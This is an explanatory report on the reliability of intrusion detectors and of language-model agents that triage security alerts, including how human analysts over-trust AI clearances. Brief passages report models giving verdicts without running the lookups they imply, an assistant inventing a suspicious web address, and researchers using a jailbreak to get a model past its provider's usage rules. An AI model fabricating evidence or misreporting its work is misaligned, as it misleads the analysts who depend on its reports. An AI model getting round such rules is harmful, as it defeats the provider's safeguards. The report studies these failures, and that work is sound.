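Recall affects precision much less than the false-positive rate does. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, lowering recall from 100% to 70% reduces precision only from about two-thirds to 58%. As a rough guide, half of all alerts are real when the false-positive rate equals the base rate multiplied by the recall. A detector for very rare events therefore needs a false-positive rate close to the base rate. This also applies to software that looks for rare threats among people.

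A detector that its vendor calls "99% accurate" can still be nearly useless. If the figure means that the detector catches 99% of attacks and correctly passes 99% of harmless records, Axelsson's office would get about 1,000 false alerts for every two real ones. If it means that the detector sorts 99% of all records correctly, software that never raised an alert would do better, at 99.998%. A buyer needs to know the recall, the false-positive rate and how many events the detector will examine, and must estimate how many of those events will be real attacks.

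Analysts also learn little from the absence of an alert. In Axelsson's office, 99.998% of records are harmless, so even a detector that could not recognise intrusions would be right about almost every record it passed as harmless.

Axelsson compared these requirements with published tests in a longer version of the paper, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, so roughly one alert in 10 to one in 1,000 would be real. The worst group included every system Axelsson classed as anomaly-based. The best signature detector and a sequence model trained on system calls came close to the requirement.

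The calculation depends on what counts as one event, as Axelsson acknowledged. An intruder who leaves traces in hundreds of records gives the detector hundreds of chances to detect the intrusion, so a SOC could wait for several suspicious records before raising an alert. Facade applies this idea by grouping events by person, which replaces tens of millions of daily decisions about events with about 100,000 decisions about people. At the same false-positive rate, fewer decisions produce fewer false alerts.

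### Unusual activity and malicious activity

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why so few organisations used anomaly detection despite extensive research on it. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector has examples only of normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspect. This works only if those examples are nearly complete, and network traffic varies too much for that. The detector may therefore flag unusual but harmless events, such as a new backup job or a misconfigured printer.

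Sommer and Paxson used the term "semantic gap" for the difference between reporting that something is abnormal and explaining what it means for the organisation. They also noted that a bad book recommendation does a shop very little harm, whereas each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do great damage. They still saw a use for machine learning in security, but advised researchers to choose narrow tasks and understand what their systems had learned.

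Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, tested detectors on attacks missing from their training data. Zaro first trained four classifiers on harmless flows and six families of attack, and set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless flows. They caught almost 100% of attacks from those families. Zaro then retrained them, leaving out one family at a time. On average, a random forest caught 76% of the missing family, XGBoost (another method based on decision trees) caught 40%, and two neural networks caught 26% and 23%. All four caught floods of traffic from many machines without having trained on them, plausibly because the training data still included similar floods from single machines.

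Two anomaly detectors trained only on harmless flows did worse, catching 10.5% and 4.6% of attacks on average. The attacks generally scored as more unusual than most harmless traffic. But few scored above the threshold that flags 1% of harmless traffic, as we would expect from Sommer and Paxson's argument. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is generous, since only 0.2% of alerts would be real at Axelsson's base rate.

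The results also depended on chance. The random forest caught more than 80% of unfamiliar port scans in two training runs and about 25% in three others, although the runs differed only in their random samples and starting values. On a second dataset, the average detection rate for attack families missing from the training data was 83% for the random forest, 71% for XGBoost and 28.5% for one neural network. A single percentage for "unknown attacks" is therefore a weak predictor of how a detector will perform elsewhere.

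Facade is the best counterexample, and it follows Sommer and Paxson's advice about narrow tasks. It uses detailed records of each employee's work to check whether an access is unusual for that person. Few organisations have such records, and the published results come from Facade's own designers. An investigator must still review its alerts, because an employee may have a good reason to open an unfamiliar file.

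### Flawed datasets

Companies rarely publish labelled records of real attacks, so researchers rely on a few public datasets. One of the most popular is CIC-IDS2017, which the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity recorded over five days on an artificial network. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen retraced how the institute made the dataset and found errors at almost every stage.

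The most common error came from the software that divided traffic into flows. A normal connection ends when both sides have signalled that they are finished, but the software ended the flow at the first signal and recorded the leftover packets as a new one. These meaningless fragments made up 25.9% of the dataset. The institute had also labelled flows as attacks by address and time, without checking their contents, so some "attacks" were connections in which the attacker sent no data. One tool was supposed to overload a web server by holding connections open, but its requests included an instruction to close them.

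Engelen and colleagues rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the flows in CIC-IDS2017. Classifiers then scored higher, so dataset errors can hide a detector's ability as well as exaggerate it. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) lists further problems in that dataset and its 2018 successor, such as duplicated packets and inconsistent timestamps, and describes repaired versions of both. The repairs are incomplete. According to *Evaluating ML-Based Anomaly Detection Across Datasets of Varied Integrity* (2024), the corrected software still handles long connections differently from the tools that monitor real networks. Zaro started with a corrected version and still had to remove about 385,000 of 2.1 million flows, nearly all exact duplicates.

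Some datasets also make the attack too easy to spot. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues re-examined a test of Kitsune, a detector built from several neural networks. The test used two hours of traffic from a small network that became infected with Mirai, a program that takes over household devices. Arp and colleagues replaced Kitsune with a simple rule that counted packets in each ten-second window and flagged unusual counts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rule caught 99.6% of the attack traffic, while Kitsune caught 88.2%. The test therefore could not justify a complex detector, though the result does not show that packet counting is a good defence in general.

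Provenance datasets have similar weaknesses. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) found that on some of them, a system can score well just by noticing unfamiliar names. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) cites a comparison by Bilot and colleagues in which a simple neural network matched or beat much more complex provenance systems.

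### Tests that leak their answers

A fair test uses data that played no part in building the detector. Arp and colleagues define data snooping as any use of information that would be unavailable in practice. For example, a researcher might choose settings by looking at the test results, train the detector on events that happened after the test period, or clean the data using statistics from the whole dataset.

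"Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security" audited 30 papers published over the previous ten years at the security field's four leading conferences. Two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt where the text was unclear. Every paper contained at least three of the mistakes. Data snooping was at least partly present in 73%, and sampling bias, meaning data that do not represent the real problem, in 90%. More than half the papers tested only in a laboratory, and more than half used unsuitable performance measures. All 49 authors who answered a survey about the findings agreed that their paper might suffer from at least one of the mistakes. Only four of the 30 papers concerned network intrusion, so the percentages describe security research broadly.

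Moon and colleagues found the same habits in newer work when they inspected the published code of nine provenance systems. Four of them, Orthrus, Velox, ThreaTrace and MAGIC, used the correct answers from the test to select a model or threshold. In an experiment with four model configurations, removing this advantage lowered their scores on a 0-to-1 ranking measure by 0.16 to 0.33. The configurations stayed in the same order, so the original comparison still held, but the original performance figures were too high.

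The scoring method can matter even more. ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms on one dataset, with a reported precision of 93.8%, but only seven of the alarms were on nodes labelled as part of the attack. Its scoring method gave credit for labelled nodes within two links of an alarm, and ignored false alarms within two links of a labelled node. If only alarms on labelled nodes count as correct, the precision is 0.7%. An alarm near an attack might still help an analyst, but Moon and colleagues found that harmless nodes were often close to attacks too. They did not establish whether the dataset's labels were correct.

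Researchers sometimes test for new attacks by altering old ones, which also inflates detection rates. Zaro's classifiers caught 91% to 99.7% of moderately altered attacks, but those figures would have overstated detection of entirely new attack families by 24 to 72 percentage points. *PIDSMaker* (2026) reports that most studies of provenance systems give results from a single training run, although results can vary considerably between runs.

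### Behaviour that changes

A detector can pass a fair test and still get worse in use, because staff change jobs, companies install new software and attackers adopt new methods. Researchers call this drift. Randomly splitting the data into training and test sets hides drift, because both sets then contain events from the same period, and even from the same attack session.

Zaro measured part of the effect by training on the earliest 70% of each kind of traffic and testing on the rest. Detection of known attacks fell only slightly for the tree-based classifiers, to 99.5% and 99.8%, and fell to 96.2% for a neural network. But the false-positive rate rose from the intended 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. A SOC would therefore have received 40% to 60% more false alerts than planned because the traffic changed during the five days of recording.

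Thresholds also depend on how much harmless data is used to set them. Velox and Orthrus raise an alert when a score exceeds the highest one in a sample of harmless activity, and a small sample is less likely to include rare harmless events. If harmless scores follow the same pattern before and after deployment, the chance that a new one exceeds the highest of *N* earlier scores is 1/(N + 1), or 1 in 1,000 for 999 earlier scores. When Moon and colleagues set one detector's threshold using only part of a day's harmless data, the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464 with the same model and test.

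Retraining can help a detector keep up with new behaviour, but it needs recent data free of undetected attacks. Facade reduces the need for retraining by describing people and files through their connections, so it can score an employee who joined after it was trained. Kantchelian and colleagues report that it copes well with such changes. A SOC with a different detector can check for drift by tracking the false-positive rate on recent activity and having analysts examine a sample of events that raised no alert.

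## How reliably can language-model agents sort alerts?

Published tests of language-model agents on alert triage have produced very different results. In one, every standard design closed at least 40% of the alerts that came from an attack, while in another the best model sorted 98% of alerts correctly. Much of the difference depends on whether the agent has to find its own evidence and how obvious the attacks are. Agents also do much better when instructed to close an alert only if they have good evidence. Even then, most of the alerts they escalate in a working SOC would probably be false alarms, because real attacks are rare.

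### One alert, from opening to verdict

Suppose someone requests a page that does not exist from a web server, and a detection rule raises an alert. The visitor may have mistyped an address, or may be an intruder trying thousands of likely folder names to see which exist, a technique called directory enumeration. The agent starts with the alert record, which contains the rule, the machine, the time and the original log line.

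The model then writes a search, for example for every event involving the same internet address in the surrounding ten minutes. Software runs the search in the SIEM and adds the result to the model's input. If the search returns hundreds of failed requests within a minute, the agent has good evidence of a scan and should escalate. If it returns nothing, there was nothing to find or the agent searched for the wrong thing. The agent can try another search or stop and write a verdict with its reasons. If the agent closes the alert, people may never look at it again.

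A model can also skip the search and write as if it had run one. Elastic, the SIEM vendor, gave more than two dozen models live tools and 21 requests about a simulated intrusion. Some models declared a file malicious or harmless without looking it up. Elastic's scoring caps such answers at 6 out of 10 even when they are right. A SOC can catch this failure by comparing each verdict with the record of searches the agent ran.

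### Five designs and what they missed

Tsegai and colleagues built a test called ALERT-BENCH in which agents must find their own evidence. They replayed four days of recorded activity, including a staged attack, into a working SIEM. They gave each agent one alert at a time, four kinds of search and a list of the machines on the network. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from the attack. They compared five common ways of organising an agent, all using GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

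| Design | How it works | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | 116 (51.6%) |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three ReAct investigations and takes a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 115 (51.1%) |
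| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions and revises | 158 (70.2%) |

(The figures for ReAct and Self-Refine follow from other totals and scores in the paper.)

Direct-Prompt, the simplest design, did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert but missed 67 more attack alerts. The five designs also missed different alerts, and only 26 of the 225 were missed by all of them. Most of the evidence was therefore available, and the result depended on how each agent looked for it.

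All 225 alerts came from one intruder's campaign, 126 of them from directory enumeration, so missing 40% of the alerts does not mean missing 40% of attacks. An analyst who received only some of those 126 would still learn that someone was scanning the server. The miss rate matters more when an attack triggers only one or two alerts.

### Why the agents closed real attacks

Tsegai and colleagues examined the transcripts of all 6,235 investigations and found that the agents treated an empty search as a sign of safety. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five designs closed at least 88% of attack alerts when their searches returned no records.

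This mistake is hard to see in the overall figures because most alerts are harmless. Across the five designs, closures after fruitless searches were correct in 937 of 1,148 cases (82%). But 82% of all alerts in the test were harmless, so an alert closed this way was no more likely to be harmless than one picked at random.

More searching did not solve the problem, because it gave the agent more chances to get empty results. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, and 11.9% after two empty searches. When their searches returned records, ReAct and Direct-Prompt escalated similar shares of attack alerts (69.7% and 72.4%). These are correlations, and some alerts may have been harder both to search for and to judge.

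Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 decisions, of which 16 became right and 79 became wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 decisions and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine raised more false alarms (65, up from 8), while Chain-of-Verification missed more attacks (it caught 67 attack alerts, down from 121). In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent had found no new records since its first decision and only reinterpreted what it already had, while it could still see its earlier reasoning.

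The agents also investigated no more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating it. A wrong closure can do far more harm than a wrong escalation, so closing ought to require more evidence. The agents ran a similar number of searches before either decision, and four of the five designs had found less when they closed an alert than when they escalated one. Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 successful searches before closing and 2.55 before escalating.

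Models can be similarly uncritical when a tool reports that something is safe. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked eleven model configurations to find security flaws in pieces of code and supplied notes from an analysis program, some of which were false. A false note that a safety check existed lowered detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, but a false note that one was missing never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the check and find it.

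The models could often have spotted the false assurances. When Liu and Gao told one model to verify each note, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised that model's accuracy by 18 points on the first set of code, but by only 7 points on new code, which was not statistically significant. Having the models verify the notes in a separate step worked better. It raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for this model and by a statistically insignificant 6 points for another. The experiment used code rather than alerts, but a SOC agent relies on the same kind of assurance when a scanner reports that a file is clean.

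### A design that makes closing harder

Tsegai and colleagues used their findings to design AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis). It divides the work among three language-model roles, called the Strategist, the Adversary and the Judge, and an ordinary program called the Executor. All four use a shared record to which they can add but from which they cannot delete. An investigation runs as follows:

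1. The Strategist chooses the searches, and the Executor runs them. The Executor records whether each search returned records, found nothing or failed, so that a broken search does not look like an empty one.
2. After at most five searches, the Strategist must commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it.
3. The Adversary reads the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict, or for missing information that could change it.
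4. The Judge weighs both sides. It may escalate only on concrete evidence of malicious activity. It may close only if the evidence supports a harmless explanation or the investigation was complete enough to justify closing. Otherwise it names the missing evidence and orders another round, up to a maximum of three.

In one case, a user logged in to a mail server seven times in three minutes from one internal address. The Strategist classified this as an automated attack, with a stated confidence of 0.95. The Adversary's rebuttal cited the lack of failed or external logins and the fact that mail programs often reconnect this way. The Judge correctly closed the alert.

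AIDA, tested on the same 1,247 alerts with the same model, missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4% of the total), of which 12 were false alarms. Processing an alert took 12.7 seconds on average and cost about 11 cents. AIDA made an average of 4.8 searches before closing an alert and 2.3 before escalating one, so it did investigate closures more thoroughly.

The argument between the roles does not explain the fall in missed attacks. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time preventing a false alarm. It never kept open an attack alert that the Strategist would have closed. Every investigation ended in the first round. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, the Strategist alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, the same number as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. It raised five false alarms and the full system raised one, a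 difference that could be due to chance.

Much of the improvement may therefore come from the Strategist's instructions, which include warnings that an alert is not necessarily harmless just because no related events are found, and that the original log line may be the only sign of a scan. This advice suits a test made up mostly of scans, and Tsegai and colleagues had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same recording. The advice is sensible and easy to copy, but it may help less with other kinds of attack.

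The choice of model also matters. On the 300 alerts, AIDA caught 9% of attack alerts with Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older open model. With the newer Gemma4 31B it caught all of them, but more than a third of its escalations were false alarms. Qwen3.5 9B, which is also small but newer, matched GPT-4.1.

### From the test to a working SOC

The main comparison covers one staged attack, and 220 of its 225 attack alerts came from directory enumeration or from scans for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. These are reconnaissance, the stage at which an intruder is still looking for a way in. Only five attack alerts were of other kinds, and AIDA missed four of them, including one of the two in which the intruder gained administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a reliable rate, but they include the later and more dangerous part of the attack. (Three of AIDA's seven misses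 were log lines that also appeared, apart from the time and a process number, in harmless activity.)

The harmless alerts were also repetitive, with three routine rules producing 981 of the 1,022. AIDA's low number of false alarms therefore mostly reflects how well it handles mail logins and ordinary network connections. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on a second recording with more varied attacks, in which 20 of 337 alerts were real. It caught 19 of them and raised two false alarms. This is encouraging, but both recordings come from the same family of datasets.

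Attacks were also far more common in the test than they would be in most SOCs. They made up 18% of its alerts. AIDA's false-positive rate was 12 in 1,022, or about 1.2%, and its recall was 96.9%. If those rates stayed the same, the base-rate formula from the previous section would give the following precision:

| Share of alerts that are real | Share of escalations that are real |
|---|---|
| 18%, as in the test | 95% |
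| 1 in 100 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8% |

If 100 of 100,000 alerts were real, AIDA would escalate about 97 of the real ones, along with some 1,170 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only about 8% of these roughly 1,270 escalations would be real. This estimate is based on just 12 false alarms, so the true share could easily be anywhere between 5% and 13%, even if a SOC's alerts resembled those in the test.

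Such a system could still be very useful. An analyst would read about 13 alerts for each real one, instead of 1,000. A SOC with 3,000 alerts a day would get about 38 escalations, which a team of ten could easily investigate, for about $330 a day in model costs. But the team would have to expect that most escalations are false and still take each one seriously. (How analysts react to an AI's verdicts is the subject of the next section.)

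The SOC would also struggle to measure what it was missing. About three of the roughly 98,700 alerts that AIDA closed would be real, so a reviewer who checked closed alerts at random would have to read about 32,000, on average, to find one. Planting simulated attacks, which the SOC knows AIDA should not close, would measure recall much faster.

### Why other tests give different scores

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive triage scores, on SIABench, a benchmark built from 135 network alerts. On 100 alerts from one dataset, GPT-5 caught 48 of the 50 real ones and raised no false alarms, for an accuracy of 98%. On 35 alerts from a second dataset, it caught four of the five real ones and again raised no false alarms, for an accuracy of 97.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 96% on the first dataset and 88.6% on the second, and the small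 GPT-4o-mini scored 75% and 51.4%.

The task is easier than ALERT-BENCH in one important way. Each SIABench alert comes with a file of about 10,000 recorded packets that contains the relevant traffic, so the agent doesn't have to work out where in a company's logs to look. This leaves much less room for searches in the wrong place, which caused many of the errors in ALERT-BENCH. GPT-5 is also a newer model than GPT-4.1, and nobody has published a test that changes one of these factors at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributes.

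SIABench also contains few alerts. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts, but a system with an underlying false-positive rate of almost 4% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing the same. AIDA's rate of 1.2% is well below that, so the SIABench results cannot show that GPT-5 would produce fewer false alarms than AIDA in a SOC where one alert in 1,000 is real.

SIABench also has 25 longer investigations, in which the agent answers a series of questions about a confirmed attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered about 82% of the questions correctly in an average case, but it got every question right in only eight cases, and GPT-5 did so in five. An early mistake often ruined later answers. For example, an agent that failed to extract a malicious document from the network traffic could not then analyse it. GPT-5 at first stopped on some cases because they triggered its provider's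 usage rules. To finish the test, Jajodia and colleagues had to use a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round such rules, and a SOC could hardly rely on that for its defences.

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, tested a more tightly structured agent at the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. They created an alert containing only the words "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with half an hour of logs from a web server, recorded either during an attack or at a quiet time. In the first call, the model chose from a short menu of prepared searches, could write one more, and picked keywords to search for in the text logs. The second call summarised the results. The third classified the alert as malicious, benign or uncertain, or triggered one more round of searches.

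Eilertsen and colleagues ran four models 100 times on each set of logs. No model classified the attack as malicious when given only the alert and a statistical overview of the logs. With the structured workflow, the models did so in an average of 93% of runs. Access to evidence may explain most of the difference, because the models without the workflow were not given the detailed logs. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* instead credits the improvement almost entirely to the structure around the model.

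The starting figure of 0% also makes the models look worse than they were. The paper's text describes them as calling the attack benign, but its results table shows that two of the four almost always answered "uncertain" and a third did so 65% of the time. Only Gemma 3 27B always answered "benign", whatever the evidence. In a SOC, an uncertain alert would normally go to a person, so most of those runs would not have dismissed the attack.

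Counting uncertain answers as escalations makes the structured workflow look less efficient. It called harmless activity malicious in 2 of 400 runs and uncertain in another 172, so a person would have had to review 43.5% of those runs. GPT-5-mini recognised the attack every time and was uncertain about the quiet period every time. Repeating one case 100 times shows how consistent a model is but gives little evidence of how it would handle other attacks. The attack tested here included 286 failed logins to a single account.

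Scores were lower on real company data. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) used several thousand past investigations from working SOCs. In its system, one agent identifies the type of alert, specialised agents gather the relevant evidence, and another agent writes the verdict. The system escalates an alert if any specialised check finds a reason to. Its F1 score for alerts that needed action was 0.78, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. The reported false-positive rate fell from 24.9% to 14.2%, and the typical time per alert rose from 45 to 152 seconds.

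Wei and colleagues describe their false-positive rate ambiguously, so comparing it with AIDA's is risky. If the rate has its usual meaning, fewer than 1% of CORTEX's escalations would be real threats when one alert in 1,000 is real. Several of the researchers work for Fluency Security, a vendor, and so had an interest in a good result, but they still reported a fairly high error rate.

Real data are harder partly because the right answer depends on the company. In CORTEX, a new account needs action if it has elevated privileges, and a login needs action if the user could not have reached its location in time. Another SOC could reasonably use different criteria. *REFINE* (2026) objects that a SOC's criteria also change over time, which is another source of drift, while CORTEX's strategy stays fixed.

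### Newer models and unmeasured work

These scores aren't a good guide to the best current models, because GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 are several generations old. Elastic's *Large language model performance matrix* rates newer models and scores alert analysis separately from six other kinds of security work. The separate scores are useful because Elastic found that models ranked differently from task to task. A model that reasons well during an open-ended search for intruders may be mediocre at choosing the right tool at each step of a response.

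Searching without an alert to start from has been much harder for models than triage. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports a test by the security company Simbian in which models had to find traces of attacks in logs. Claude Opus 4.6 found 4.49% of them, at about $18 a run, and GPT-5 found 2.24%, at about $1. Some models treated the task as complete and stopped with searches left. As with the early closures in ALERT-BENCH, the agent had no rule for how much searching was enough. Simbian, which sells AI for SOCs, argues that the software around the model supplies what is missing.

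SentinelLABS criticises security benchmarks more broadly for testing isolated questions, while analysts work through queues of related alerts, are interrupted, and have to decide when to ask for help. None of the four benchmarks it reviewed measures how long a team takes to detect or contain an attack. All four use language models to write questions or mark answers, sometimes models from the same company as the one under test. ALERT-BENCH avoids some of these faults, since its agents must find their own evidence and its answers come from a record of the staged attack, but it still scores each alert separately. An agent that recognised the first alert of a scan would get no credit for grouping the other 125 with it, although such grouping could save an analyst more time than a small gain in accuracy.

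## Do analysts catch the AI's mistakes?

Analysts catch some of the AI's mistakes, but they often miss real threats that it has called harmless. In a randomised trial of a Microsoft agent that sorts suspicious emails, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the threats it had wrongly cleared, while analysts who worked without the agent missed 17%. The agent's false alarms had a much smaller effect on analysts, if any. Many SOCs rely on human reviewers to catch their agents' errors, but reviewers who tend to agree with wrong clearances offer less protection than those SOCs may assume.

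### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can cause errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. For example, if an intruder logs in to an accountant's account and an analyst never looks at the login because the software raised no alert, the analyst makes an error of omission. If the accountant logged in while on a business trip and the analyst disables the account because the software flagged the login as hostile, the analyst makes an error of commission.

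The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) summarises human-factors research on how people used automated systems without AI in aviation and in monitoring tasks. People overlooked problems that the system failed to flag, and they also followed its incorrect advice. Some missed signs that the system was wrong, and others trusted its judgement above their own. In a more recent experiment, 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Checking a verdict in a SOC often takes considerable effort, because the evidence is spread across several tools.

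If an agent's clearances are right 95% of the time, an analyst who accepts them will usually be right too. To measure the harm of relying on a machine's advice, an experiment has to compare how people perform with and without it on cases where the advice is wrong.

### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) did this with phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or opening malicious files. Employees report suspicious emails, and the SOC has to sort them. Most reported emails are harmless. Of the 93 that Bono drew at random from reports by Microsoft's own staff, 11 were malicious.

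The trial recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside Microsoft and gave each of them 25 emails to classify. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy. A control group of 52 saw the emails in random order with no mention of AI. An informed group of 56 saw the agent's verdicts and short explanations, with the emails it had flagged at the front of the queue. They also learned that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its clearances were correct. The remaining 59 saw the emails in the same order as the informed group but did not know an agent had sorted them.

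The agent had classified all 93 emails correctly, so Bono planted errors. Each queue contained one real threat that the agent appeared to have cleared and one harmless email that it appeared to have flagged, each with a plausible explanation.

| The agent's verdict | The analyst's error | Informed group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly cleared a threat | Missed the threat | 46% | 17% |
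| Correctly flagged a threat | Missed the threat | 12% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged a harmless email | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Correctly cleared a harmless email | Called it malicious | 14% | 35% |

Only the differences in the top and bottom rows are statistically significant. Informed analysts agreed more often with the agent's clearances, right or wrong. This usually helped them, since 19 of the 20 cleared emails in each queue were harmless, but it made them much more likely to miss the harmful one.

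Bono concludes that analysts did not accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without scrutiny. Analysts who saw the verdicts accepted 54% of the false alarms, but a control group working without AI called 48% of the same kind of email malicious. The analysts who saw the verdicts also spent about 50% longer on malicious emails. The evidence on false alarms is weak because each analyst saw only one planted example, and the results are consistent with a true difference of as much as 25 percentage points.

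Each analyst also saw only one wrongly cleared threat, so the main result is based on about 26 misses among 56 people and 9 among 52. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain. Some of it could come from the order of the emails, because the informed group reached the cleared ones last. Comparing the results with those of the group that had the same order without the verdicts could settle this, but Bono's breakdown of errors omits that group.

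The trial's best-known result is that the agent helped analysts find up to 6.5 times as many threats per minute. This figure compares control analysts who read every email with informed analysts who read only the flagged ones, and it assumes the agent makes no mistakes. Nobody in the trial read only the flagged emails, and Bono calculated the figure from the analysts' times and error rates. If a fifth of the emails are malicious and the agent has precision and recall of 0.8, the gain falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from skipping the cleared emails and the rest from the verdicts and explanations.

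Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, and recommends closing cleared emails without human review, as the product already does. But the trial was randomised and its error rates are public, so anyone can test that recommendation.

### Should people review what the agent clears?

Bono argues that people who see a clearance tend to agree with it, so having them review cleared emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection. Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 100 are malicious, and the agent has precision and recall of 0.8. It flags 100 emails, 80 of them malicious, and clears 900, which include the other 20 threats. The trial's error rates and times give the following results for those 900 emails:

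| Policy for cleared emails | Threats caught (of 20) | Harmless emails called malicious (of 880) | Analyst time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close automatically | 0 | 0 | None |
| Review with the verdict visible | About 11 | About 123 | About 27 hours |
| Review without the verdict | About 17 | About 308 | About 36 hours |

The times assume 1.8 minutes per email with the verdict and 2.4 without it. (Bono's paper labels these figures as seconds, but they match its totals for 25 emails only if they are minutes.)

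Analysts who review cleared emails with the verdict visible therefore find about one threat every two and a half hours. They would need three to five hours to review the 100 flagged emails and would find about 70 threats, or one every three or four minutes. A SOC that can't review both should start with the flagged emails.

Automatic closure is the right policy when analysts are scarce and other defences would probably limit the damage from a missed email, for instance by blocking its link or detecting the login that follows. It also makes more sense as the agent improves. With recall of 0.95, the cleared emails would contain only five threats, and analysts would spend about ten hours reviewing emails for each threat they found.

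But Bono's conclusion is too broad. Even with the verdict visible, reviewers caught more than half of the wrongly cleared threats. The control group caught 83%, which is a reason to hide the verdict from reviewers rather than stop using them. If a fraudulent email could persuade the accountant to send a large payment to a criminal, catching it is worth two and a half hours. A SOC could therefore close most cleared emails automatically but have people review those sent to finance staff and system administrators before seeing the verdict. It could also have people review a random sample of the rest to estimate how many threats the agent misses.

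Real reviewers would probably catch fewer threats than these figures suggest. Bono planted errors on emails the agent had classified correctly, and the emails that deceive a real agent may be harder for people too. One in five emails in the trial was malicious, compared with one in 45 of the cleared emails in this example, and reviewers may pay less attention when threats are rarer. Hiding the verdict also works only if reviewers can't guess it, so the SOC would have to mix some flagged emails in with the cleared ones.

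The trade-off is different for tips about people. Each American fusion centre receives only a few a day, so saving reading time is little reason by itself to let software close any tip that no analyst has read.

### Fourteen months in a university SOC

The Microsoft trial tested first-time users of the agent. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues, 2026) examines everyday work in a university's SOC, where the researchers spent 14 months. Two of them worked there as tier-1 analysts and built an agent called the Companion. It searches the logs, checks addresses against threat intelligence, identifies the device and its owner, and drafts a report. It can't change anything on the SOC's systems.

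For the last four months, experienced analysts could use the Companion whenever they wanted. The study covers 108 tickets, each recording an alert and its investigation. Six analysts worked on the tickets, and three of them handled 100. Analysts reused at least part of the Companion's text in 98 of the 108 final reports (91%), but kept its verdict in only 72 (67%) and its recommendation in 74 (69%). They evidently judged its conclusions separately from its evidence.

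Almost all the changes made the verdict less serious. Of the alerts the Companion had called uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless and upgraded only two to malicious. They also downgraded eight that it had called malicious. They accepted all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts. (The figures for downgraded and accepted verdicts are calculated from other totals in the paper.) The Companion may have been right all 38 times, but nobody independently checked. Similarly, people in the Microsoft trial questioned the agent's alarms more than its clearances.

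Many of the changes reflected local knowledge. Fifteen of the 26 uncertain alerts came from a rule about a service that students at the university commonly use to make a private computer reachable from the internet. In seven cases the Companion labelled the alert malicious and the analyst labelled it harmless. One was a clear error by the Companion, which reported malware on a computer when the alert had only mentioned that malware as background. The other six were judgement calls, such as whether an attack that the firewall had already blocked should count as malicious.

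The Companion also invented a suspicious web address on one ticket, which the analyst discovered by asking where it came from. Banstola and colleagues see this as a sign that analysts stayed alert. However, analysts sent a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and the study could not measure how many inventions went unnoticed.

Analysts barely used the Companion until it made its evidence easier to check. At first it reported its search results as text, and analysts used it on only three tickets in about four weeks. The researchers then added screenshots of the original pages, which the Companion's text-only model could not have made up. In the last four weeks, after a further change to the report's layout, analysts used it on nearly half of the SOC's tickets. A screenshot shows what a search returned, but not whether the Companion searched for the right thing.

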